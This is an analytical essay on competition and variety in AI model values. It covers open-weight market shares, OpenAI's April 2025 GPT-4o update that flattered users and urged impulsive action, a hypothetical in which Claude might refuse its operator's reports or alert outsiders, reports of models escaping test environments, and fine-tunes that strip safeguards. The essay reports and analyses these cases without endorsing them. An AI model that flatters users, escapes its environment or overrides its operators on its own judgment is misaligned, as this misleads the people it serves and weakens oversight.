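### A dominant firm with a competitive fringe

Economists model markets like this as one large firm beside many small suppliers, called the competitive fringe. Each supplier in the fringe is too small to affect the price, so it sells as much as is profitable at the price the large firm sets. The large firm works out how much the fringe will sell at each price and chooses the price that earns it the most from the remaining customers.

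Suppose that customers buy 120 − p units at price p, that the large firm's unit cost is 20, and that the fringe supplies p − 20 units. The large firm can then sell the remaining 140 − 2p units. Its profit is highest at a price of 45, where it sells 50 units and the fringe sells 25. The table compares this with having no fringe and with a fringe that supplies twice as much at any price.

| | No fringe | Fringe | Doubled fringe |
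|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 70 | 45 | 37 |
| Large firm's sales | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fringe's sales | 0 | 25 | 33 |
| Large firm's profit | 2,500 | 1,250 | 833 |

The fringe of small suppliers lowers the price a great deal with only a third of the sales. This effect depends on how much more the fringe can supply when the price rises, and the number of suppliers in it has no separate effect. In the model, they all sell the same product as the large firm.

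*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, yet processed less than 30 percent of the tokens in the study's data. If customers had regarded the products as equal, they would have switched. They may have cared about differences in reliability or support rather than values.

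Now suppose that the small suppliers compete on variety instead of price, so all the models cost the same. Users' tastes are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (very gentle) to 100 (very blunt). The leading model is at 50 and is worth 100 points to a user whose taste is also 50. Its value falls by one point for each step between its manner and the user's taste. The small suppliers' models are less capable and worth 80 points, but there is one for every taste.

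A user at 10 gets 60 points from the leader and 80 from a suitable fringe model, so they switch. Everyone more than 20 steps from the middle does the same, which gives the fringe 60 percent of users. The average benefit rises from 75 points to 84. If the gap in ability were 10 points instead of 20, the fringe would win 80 percent of users, and if it were 50 or more, the fringe would win none. The fringe's share therefore depends on its capability as much as on its variety.

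The leader can also respond by replacing its single model with a gentler one at 25 and a blunter one at 75. The fringe's share then falls to 20 percent, but the average benefit rises again, to 88 points. If the leader learned from the fringe that people wanted those two models, the fringe contributed to this gain despite losing most of its users.

Some users do choose a less capable model for its character. Demirer and colleagues found that people mostly used models well short of the frontier for role-play and translation. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study by the venture capital firm a16z, found that usage clusters strongly around models' personalities, which helps explain why some models stay popular without leading any academic test. Role-play is an unusual use, though, and people may want quite different traits in a legal adviser than in an entertaining character.

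### Derivatives and their base models

By simple count, there are a great many open-weight models and community versions of them. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models by August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own report. Constellation Research quotes the same report as listing 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). These totals depend heavily on the definition used. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 models in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

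Many derivatives are not experiments. *Quantization*, for example, stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. At least 28,531 of the Qwen derivatives are conversions to GGUF, a file format popular for quantized models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) gives the example of an IBM model with 18 direct descendants, only five of which were fine-tunes.

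Hardly anyone uses most of the rest. About 86 percent of all models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If the same proportion held for Qwen's derivatives, around 22,000 would have reached 200. Most of those were probably built for a task such as programming or document search. No one has counted the versions meant to treat users differently, but a few hundred serious attempts would be a more cautious guess than 150,000.

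There are far fewer base models than derivatives. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the fine-tunes and adapters people made from them, excluding format conversions and anything with five or fewer downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, when Meta's share was 11 percent and Google's was about 10 percent. The squared shares add up to about 0.5, and the inverse of that sum gives an effective number of about two base families. The same formula, applied to shares of computing power, gives about 4.5 for the five leading frontier developers.

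Versions of one base model are likely to succeed and fail together, so we can estimate their combined value with the earlier model of correlated search. A thousand trials with a correlation of 0.75 have an expected gain of about 1.6 standard deviations, roughly the same as 12 independent trials. With a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about four independent trials. The expected gain is still larger than at the frontier, where five developers with a correlation of 0.75 gain less than 0.6 standard deviations. These estimates assume that somebody identifies the best of the thousand.

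### The gap in capability

The best open models are close to the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the leading open model scored three points below the leading closed one on a widely used index, at 60 percent of the price. Open models lagged by about four months on average. The gap was larger in expert professional work, where Anthropic's Fable 5 led Moonshot's K3 by 92 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 63 percent of direct comparisons.

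Most community versions are much further behind, because few people can afford to adapt the largest models. The biggest open model of 2026 has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Just storing them at the usual precision takes about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost no models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads they tracked.

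A trial on a small model can therefore mislead. Users who reject a candid chatbot with 8 billion parameters may dislike candour itself, or only candid criticism from a model that often gets the facts wrong. They could welcome the same candour from a frontier model.

### Shares of traffic

Many developers send their requests through a gateway, which gives access to many models through one interface. OpenRouter, the best-known gateway, processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In August, eight of its ten most used models were open-weight. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz puts open models' share at 69.1 percent of the classifiable tokens in OpenRouter's data. He uses Hayek's phrase about competition as a motto for this finding.

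Open-weight models have grown just as fast on a gateway run by the cloud company Vercel. Their share of its tokens rose from 11 percent in April 2026 to a record 62 percent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) puts the share for all of August at 56 percent.

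These shares do not describe the whole market. Gateways don't record traffic that goes directly to a developer or through a consumer app, and Longpre and colleagues found that OpenRouter's figures are skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere. According to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), Google alone handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect to it directly. That is about 320 trillion a week, or 1.5 times OpenRouter's total. If we count all of Google's direct traffic as closed and add it to OpenRouter's total, the open share falls from 69 percent to about 27 percent.

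The gateways also miss some use of open models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on versions customised by its customers. Adding those 280 trillion tokens a week brings the open share back up to about half. But this total leaves out everything customers buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the true share is unknown. Lambert calls all the available measures very imprecise.

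Tokens are also a poor measure of how many people are trying a model's values. A programming agent can process millions of tokens on one task, while a person asking whether to leave a job may use a thousand. In June 2026, the five busiest models on OpenRouter by tokens were all open, yet Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together received nearly half of the requests. DeepSeek took the lead in requests in August. Gateway figures also leave out consumer apps, such as Google's Gemini with its billion monthly users, where people hold most of their personal conversations. The figures therefore almost certainly overstate the fringe's share of conversations in which candour and comfort conflict.

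In June, open models processed 29 percent of Vercel's tokens but accounted for less than 4 percent of spending. Anthropic's models processed 32 percent of tokens and accounted for 61 percent of spending, about 14 times as much per token as open models. A leading developer that watches its revenue would barely notice competition from open models.

Most open traffic does not go to community versions either. Two models that DeepSeek itself released handled 38 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in that November week. Gateway traffic may therefore reflect the success of a few Chinese laboratories, which all follow the same content rules at home, more than a growing variety of values.

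### Models built for different values

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a public model from scratch. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. By the same calculation as before, renting the chips for that much training would cost roughly $9 million, less than a frontier developer may spend in a day.

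The Swiss team also wrote a charter that draws on national traditions such as neutrality and the search for consensus, and used it to score possible answers to controversial questions. The team is close to the kind of developer the discovery argument requires, one that has no investors to please, states its own values and trains towards them. However, its cultural tests mostly measured what the model knows about different countries, and such knowledge does not show that the model is more even-handed than ChatGPT.

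The Qatar Computing Research Institute chose Fanar's training material so that the model would reflect Islamic values and Arab cultures. It trained one version from scratch but built another by further training Google's Gemma, so that version is partly an American model. Fanar's published results include a test called ACVA, which asks for yes-or-no judgments on statements about Arab culture. An earlier Arabic project had used an OpenAI model to write those statements, so a high score shows familiarity with the culture as that model described it. The score is little help in predicting what Fanar would advise a user torn between a parent's wishes and their own.

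The best-known community fine-tunes include Hermes, from Nous Research, an American group that began as an online collective. Most developers give their model a fixed character, but Nous trains Hermes to adopt almost any character that the user's instructions describe. Its underlying value is that users should decide how a model treats them. Hermes 3 used Meta's Llama as its base, and a later version used Qwen. (Some other community versions exist mainly to remove a model's safeguards, which makes harmful uses easier.)

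The clearest test is R1 1776, a commercial fine-tune of DeepSeek's R1 that the search company Perplexity published in February 2025, less than a month after R1's release. Perplexity retrained the model to answer questions on which R1 followed the Chinese government's line. Its staff identified about 300 such subjects and trained the model on about 40,000 requests about them. In the company's own tests, on more than 1,000 examples, the new version answered freely and reasoned as well as the original.

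In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with an automated method that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. At full precision, the model mostly avoided refusals in line with the Chinese government's position, but they returned after quantization, which compresses the model. The retraining had therefore not entirely removed the old pattern. Many people run quantized copies, so they could get answers that Perplexity thought it had trained away.

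Some developers express their values in how they run their projects. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence meant to keep recordings with the communities that gave them. South Korea has named five companies as national champions, mainly so that the country has competitive models of its own. Both projects add independent developers, but we learn little from either about how a chatbot should treat a hopeful entrepreneur.

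None of these tests puts the models through the same conflicts between values, so it is unclear how much the models add to the variety at the frontier. Finding out would not be hard, because Zhang and colleagues' stress test already supplies more than 300,000 suitable requests. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $0.40 per million tokens, answering them all with a cheap open model would cost about $120. Scoring the answers would cost more but would still fit well within a research budget.

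### Inherited traits, missing feedback and the supply of weights

Because fine-tuning tends to bring out preferences that a base model already has, a fringe that depends mainly on two base models may vary less than its makers intend. Perplexity's R1 1776 suggests how this could happen unnoticed. The fringe also includes work by large companies, since most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters now build on Chinese ones. But Perplexity did change the behaviour it targeted, and Maiya and colleagues changed three different base models. Inherited traits are probably most likely to persist where nobody thought to look for them.

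I would put more weight on the lack of feedback, if only because more bases would not cure it.

Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home sends nothing back to its maker. If users prefer a fine-tune's answers to the original's 55 percent of the time, the fine-tune's maker would need about 780 comparisons to have a good chance of distinguishing this from an even split. A model with 200 downloads will never get that many. Hugging Face found that interest in a new open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. That is too short to learn whether candid advice about a business turned out well.

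Businesses could supply some of the missing evidence by comparing models, but Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others sent over 90 percent of their requests to one. By contrast, teams making more than 10 million requests a month on Vercel's gateway regularly used 35 models on average. These teams choose mostly for cost and accuracy on a task, however, so their choices are weak evidence of which model treats people well.

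The fringe also depends on a few companies continuing to publish weights, and their commercial reasons for doing so can change. Alibaba cannot recall the models it has released, but they would soon be out of date if it stopped releasing new ones. According to Shrivastava, Mozilla links Chinese releases to a national strategy of making foreign developers dependent on Chinese models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* also describes openness as part of leading Chinese companies' long-term competitive strategy. Openness can last longer as part of a strategy than as part of a marketing campaign, but a government that encourages open release can also restrict it.

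Developers have switched their main base model before. Meta's models were the base for 44 percent of new derivatives in August 2024, and by February 2026 most developers had moved to Alibaba's Qwen. Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer of 2026. If Alibaba stopped releasing open models, community development would therefore suffer for a year or so but would probably survive, as long as at least one other company near the frontier kept releasing them.

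### Copying by frontier developers

The usual reply to these objections is that the fringe only has to find something worth copying, even if it wins few users and lags behind the frontier. A frontier developer can download a community version, read its maker's description and often inspect the training examples. It can then train the same trait into a much better model and offer that model to hundreds of millions of people.

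Free copying gives commercial firms less reason to experiment, but hobbyists and public universities are not trying to profit from a success. The Swiss team, for example, would presumably be pleased if OpenAI adopted its charter. Such developers may therefore keep experimenting even when free copying discourages commercial firms.

The weak point is that frontier developers may not notice good values in community fine-tunes. It is hard to name a model value that a frontier developer demonstrably took from one. A fringe with 4 percent of the spending takes too little revenue to force a response. A good idea with 150 downloads is also easy to miss among hundreds of thousands of derivatives. Developers may also ignore a trait that serves users well but makes less money.

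A developer that spots a promising trait can test it on a small share of its own users and collect 780 comparisons within minutes, so it doesn't have to rely on the scant evidence from the model's maker.

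## ChatGPT's personality tests: variety inside one firm

OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT on a small share of its users before releasing them to everyone. In April 2025 it tested an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's standard model at the time. The test users liked the update, so OpenAI released it, but four days later the company began to withdraw it because it flattered people. OpenAI has explained this mistake in unusual detail, which makes the episode a good case for examining whether one firm that runs many experiments can replace several firms that run a few each.

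### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company changes a model's character. Staff test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones in a single candidate model. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The signals include correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal therefore determines much of the model's character.

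The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version praised people too readily, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

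Before the release, the candidate did well in automated tests of mathematics, programming and chat. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. The results favoured the update. They covered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how people used the product.

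Experienced staff who chatted with the candidate were less sure. Some worried about its tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody named flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than these vague doubts and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

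OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that their plan is brilliant and regret it only after spending their savings on the plan. A test that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over a few days records only the initial enjoyment.

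OpenAI found the problem within days through complaints and its own monitoring, before many customers could have left. A competitor's success played no part in the correction, and market pressure would have worked more slowly. But flattery this blatant is easy to notice, and a milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed.

### GPT-4o's return and the personality settings

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some subscribers protested that they preferred the old model's warmth or needed time to move creative work to a new one, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) says these complaints shaped its next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users revolted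 again, partly because the newer model had a colder personality.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and a tenth of a percent of them is half a million people. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so its share among people who had the choice was higher. At $20 a month, half a million subscribers pay $120 million a year, and an independent company with that income might well have kept the model running. OpenAI preferred to concentrate on the models that most people used.

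It is less clear that OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o. People missed its warmth, but OpenAI had withdrawn a version of the same model for flattering users, and people's attachment to a chatbot is weak evidence that it is good for them.

After the April episode, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky styles in November 2025. In December OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists, each with three levels. *Apply personality to all your chats*, a magazine guide, lists seven styles besides the default, which makes 648 possible combinations of style and control settings.

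These styles all run on the same model, however. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* tells users they can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". According to OpenAI, someone who picks the Friendly style and asks for code gets ordinary code, and a saved memory can override the style. Most of the styles change only how an answer sounds, though Candid may come close to a difference in values if it makes ChatGPT quicker to point out a flaw in a business plan.

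*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with this case. After a bad day at work, a user with little savings and no other job lined up asks for a resignation letter, effective immediately. One model first goes through the user's savings, health insurance and chances of finding work. Another writes the letter at once, on the grounds that an adult knows their own situation best. Either model could respond warmly or coolly, with or without emoji.

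Mitic and colleagues tested successive models from six developers on this and nine other conflicts, rewording each many times. In the two low-stakes cases where autonomy conflicted with another value, the oldest GPT model sided with the user's autonomy in 7 of 30 consistent answers, and the newest in none of 42. OpenAI added tones to ChatGPT at about the time its models stopped varying on this question. The study tested the models' default behaviour, so a user's instructions might still lead them to side with autonomy.

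OpenAI also changes the models behind the personality settings and the instructions those models follow. On 22 January 2026 it rewrote the standing instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. It removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March, about four months after their release, although OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said software developers would keep access. In October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users on the Plus, Pro and business plans got GPT-6 Sol, and Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna. Someone who chose a personality in November 2025 and kept it has used it with at least three different models within a year.

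### How many people an A/B test needs

Suppose half of ChatGPT's users come back the day after a conversation, and OpenAI wants to know whether a warmer version would raise that to 51 percent. It gives the warm version to one random group and the current version to another. The number of people it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of return. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent of tests in which the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.50 and 0.51, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,200 people in each group. A difference half as large would take four times as many.

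The whole test needs about 78,400 people, or one in 6,400 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. With 1 percent of those users, OpenAI could compare 126 new versions with the current one at the same time. If none of the 126 were better or worse than the current version, about six would still appear to differ by chance. A stricter standard that prevents nearly all such false positives needs about 96,000 people per version, or 12 million in all, which is 2.4 percent of users. A developer with a million users could fill only 25 groups under the looser standard, even if it enrolled every user.

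Comparisons between rival firms take longer and are harder to interpret. ChatGPT and Claude differ in ability, price and reputation as well as personality, and people choose which to use. If Claude's users were happier, the cause might be Claude's candour or the kind of person who chooses it. A firm that randomly assigns its own users to different versions avoids this problem, because the groups differ only in the version they get.

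Testing on more users does not make slow results arrive sooner, though. To learn whether candid advice about a business was useful, a developer has to wait until the business succeeds or fails. That would take longer than OpenAI has kept many of its models in ChatGPT.

### What the firm chooses to measure

The April test had enough users. It correctly showed that they liked the update, and testing a hundred times as many would have given the same result.

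When the measure is slightly wrong, testing more versions can make the outcome worse. Suppose a version's score is the sum of its real benefit to users and its flattery, which vary independently and by the same amount across versions, and the firm releases the version with the highest score. On average, the released version will be 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in both real benefit and flattery if the firm tests ten versions, and 1.8 above in both if it tests a hundred.

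| Harm done by each unit of flattery | Net gain, best of 10 versions | Net gain, best of 100 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The firm should test as many versions as it can if flattery does little harm, but if flattery does more harm than the real benefit does good, every extra version makes things worse, and the firm can't tell from the scores. A rival may use the same thumbs-up button, but one that judges its models by, say, how customers feel about them a year later will choose differently, and people can then compare the two firms' models.

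Measures based on users also leave out everyone else the model affects. Darmon and Reed, in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, imagine a chemical manufacturer that has Claude write its quarterly groundwater reports. Claude works out that somebody has been falsifying the figures and that the aquifer supplying a nearby town has been contaminated for years. The manufacturer repeatedly dismisses its concerns. Claude might then comply under protest, refuse to file the reports or alert someone outside the company. In an A/B test on manufacturers like this one, the more compliant version would win easily, because the town's residents don't get to rate the model.

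To improve its measures, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for flattery before every release, and let volunteers try some models early. These changes would probably catch another update like the one in April. But OpenAI would still decide what counts as long-term satisfaction and how much weight to give it against everything else.

### Hierarchies and the fate of unusual projects

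A proposed personality also needs approval from the firm's own staff. The theorem that two firms may run as many research projects as two hundred treats each firm as a single decision-maker. In separate work, Sah and Stiglitz studied *hierarchies*, in which reviewers examine a project in turn and any of them can reject it. In a *polyarchy*, by contrast, a project goes ahead as soon as one reviewer approves it.

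Farrell and colleagues combined hierarchies with the model of competition in which only a sole success pays. In their version, some proposed projects are good and the rest have no chance of success. Let ω₀ be the share of proposals that are good, γ the chance that a reviewer approves a good one, and β the chance that a reviewer approves a bad one. After L layers of review, the share of good projects among those approved is

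ω(L) = ω₀γᴸ / [ω₀γᴸ + (1 − ω₀)βᴸ]

In an example using Farrell and colleagues' figures, a firm has 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are good, and its reviewers approve 60 percent of good proposals and 40 percent of bad ones. The first layer of review passes 120 good proposals and 320 bad ones. The second passes 72 good and 128 bad, and the third 43 good and 51 bad. The three layers raise the share of good proposals from 20 to 46 percent, but the firm conducts 1,640 reviews to approve 94 proposals, or about 17 reviews for each, and rejects 157 of the 200 good ones.

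Each approved project costs 5 to run, not counting reviews. A good one succeeds a tenth of the time, and a sole success is worth 300. The last three columns show how many projects the whole industry runs at three different costs per review.

| Layers | Good projects among those approved | Reviews per approved project | Projects if reviews are free | Projects at 0.2 per review | Projects at 0.5 per review |
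|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.3 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 2 | 36% | 7.2 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| 3 | 46% | 17.4 | 22 | 11 | 1 |

At 0.8 per review, three layers stop research completely, so cost is one reason more layers can mean fewer projects. The other reason applies even when reviews are free. Better screening makes each project more likely to succeed, which encourages firms to run more of them, but it also makes it more likely that another project will succeed and destroy the prize. In Farrell and colleagues' equations, better screening adds projects when the industry can expect fewer than one success in total and removes them when it can expect more. This is why the free-review column stops rising at three layers.

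Fewer projects doesn't necessarily mean less progress. When reviews are free, going from two layers of review to three cuts the number of projects to 22 but raises the chance of at least one success from 55 to 64 percent. Lost ideas matter more in value discovery than in this model, where all successes are equally good and proposals never run out. If only one person at a firm has thought of a certain kind of candour and the idea is mistakenly rejected, the firm may never try it.

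In April 2025, some OpenAI testers had doubts about a flattering update to ChatGPT but could not block its release. The company has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. This extra check would presumably have stopped the flattering update, but it could also stop a good model whose bluntness feels slightly off to people who have spent years with a gentler one.

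Several firms together behave a little like a polyarchy, since one may accept an idea that another rejects. Suppose each reviewer has only a 30 percent chance of approving an unusual but good idea. The idea then has a 2.7 percent chance of passing one firm's three layers of review. If five such firms judge independently, the chance that at least one tries it is about 13 percent. With five small firms that have one reviewer each, the chance is 83 percent, but many bad ideas would get through too.

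Farrell and colleagues' analysis also suggests that firms with larger market shares will build more layers, because they have more to gain from success. So the developer with the most users to test on may also have the most people who can reject an idea.

### "A Thousand AI Constitutions"

*A Thousand AI Constitutions* (2026) proposes that each frontier developer should create many kinds of AI from constitutions that reflect different values. At present a developer writes one constitution and uses it to train all its models. The paper argues that variety would reduce risk, increase political legitimacy, create what it calls emergent value, and prevent one set of values from becoming locked in.

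A single developer can compare at least some different model values itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes training one model on principles gathered from the public and comparing it with another trained on a developer's established principles. The models did equally well in language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social measures, and the two responded differently to contentious subjects.

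People also seem to want variety. Mitic and colleagues asked 1,649 American adults and 23 models to choose in ten conflicts between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Autonomy came first for 19 percent of people and helpfulness for 18 percent, but neither came first for any model. They then calculated how far the best available model falls short of each person's ideal. The average shortfall would be 47 percent smaller if people could choose between two imaginary models, one devoted to honesty and the other to autonomy, than if they could choose among all 23 real ones.

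The 47 percent depends on an odd feature of the measure, which can score a model with only one value above a model that matches a person's values exactly. The measure multiplies the person's weight on each value by the model's weight and adds up the results. If someone puts 30 percent on autonomy, 20 percent on each of two other values and 15 percent on each of the last two, a model with exactly these weights scores 0.215, while a model with all its weight on autonomy scores 0.30. For the same reason, a single imaginary model with all its weight on honesty does about as well as the 23 real ones. Under a different measure that rewards matching, Mitic and colleagues found that the best small menu consists of three mixed models. The finding that no model puts autonomy first does not depend on either measure.

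Developers have reasons to offer fewer variants than people want. Each variant needs its own safety testing, monitoring and paperwork, however few people use it, and can damage the whole firm's reputation. Mitic and colleagues add that a middle position is easier to defend against critics on every side. Shared testing would reduce the cost per variant, but the risk to reputation remains as long as all the variants carry the same company's name.

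How well the paper's four arguments hold up depends largely on what the variants have in common. One argument is that variety reduces risk, because if a thousand AIs have different values and one set turns out badly, the others can go on working. But a developer would almost certainly train them all from one or two base models, so any flaw in the base would affect every variant, and the thousand might amount to only a handful of independent trials. Variety also increases the chance that at least one model goes wrong. If each constitution has one chance in a thousand of producing a dangerous model, a developer with a thousand constitutions has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Where a single dangerous model could do great damage, that risk outweighs the benefit of variety.

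Legitimacy improves if people can choose an AI that shares their values instead of accepting a company's. But the company still decides which options to offer, and it can apply different rules to favoured customers. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude's constitution does not govern the version that Anthropic supplies to the US military. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic alone decided, for all its models, to keep two limits, one of which rules out fully autonomous weapons.

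Lawfare describes a broad federal effort to dictate the values of AI through executive orders, purchasing rules and legal action, and says developers' constitutions could be a route for further intervention. A government that wants to remove a value from a thousand variants at one firm has to persuade only that firm, but if the variants were spread across five firms, one might refuse.

The argument from emergent value is the closest to Hayek's, since a mixture of AIs might produce benefits that nobody designed. Common ownership weakens this argument the least, because different models can learn from one another or correct one another's mistakes even if one company runs them all. The main limit is that no variant is likely to argue for something that would cost the company money. A developer that earns a commission on purchases has the same reason to make all thousand of its AIs good at selling.

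Protection against lock-in is the weakest part of the case for variety inside one firm. A closed model lasts only as long as its owner runs it, and OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows how easily an owner can end a version that people still want. A thousand constitutions at one company would prevent lock-in only until its budget, leadership or taste changed, because the company could then quickly close all but one.

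### What needs a separate owner

One firm can supply any variety that scores well on its own measure and that its owners don't object to. This includes tone, warmth and format, and probably much of the variation in how soon a model criticises a plan or how far it defers to an adult's decision. A large developer can explore these faster than five rivals could, and testing them on randomly assigned groups of users makes the results easier to trust. It can also serve tastes too rare to support a company of their own, although it may choose not to, as when OpenAI retired GPT-4o while some people still used it.

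Trying different measures requires separately owned firms, because a firm cannot use its own measure to discover that the measure is wrong. So does trying values that would cost a firm money, such as a readiness to recommend a competitor or to tell heavy users to close the app. Separately owned firms are also more likely to train different base models, and one firm can continue an approach that all the others have abandoned.

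A firm could give up some of this control without breaking itself up. It could let an outside body choose how a few of its variants are measured, much as China's regulators once made Western Digital run Hitachi's disk business separately. It could also promise to publish the weights of any model it retires. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, half a million people could have kept using the model elsewhere, and other developers could have studied what those people valued in it. But if the model then turned out to do harm, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it as it had withdrawn the April update.

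## The White House accord of September 2026: shared safety rules and differing values

Separate ownership of AI developers leads to variety in model values only while the owners remain free to choose different values. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of voluntary safety commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind.) The signatories include the owners of all five developers with the most computing power. If those owners ever agreed on how candid a chatbot should be, the leading American developers would test one approach to candour instead of five.

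### Four layers of controls

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find
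- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the problems get fixed

The accord's language about hacking followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI escaped their test environments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The text leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

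*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates set in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

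The January standards are internal, so the six companies could each write different ones. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, which could remove those differences. At the White House, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described developers as "moving together as one".

### Earlier joint commitments

AI companies had made joint promises before. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and good practice, and its members later agreed to exchange information about threats and dangerous capabilities. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

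| Undertaking | Companies | What they agreed | What each still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 4 at first | To cooperate on safety research and good practice | How its own models behave |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at first | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds | Where the thresholds lie |
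| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | To have four layers of controls and audits | What the controls allow |

The Seoul text is stricter than the accord in one respect, because it includes a promise to stop. It also has a wider range of signatories, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) and France's Mistral, whereas the accord includes no Chinese or European company. But each Seoul signatory chose its own thresholds, and some were slow to publish them. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies in early 2025, around the deadline.

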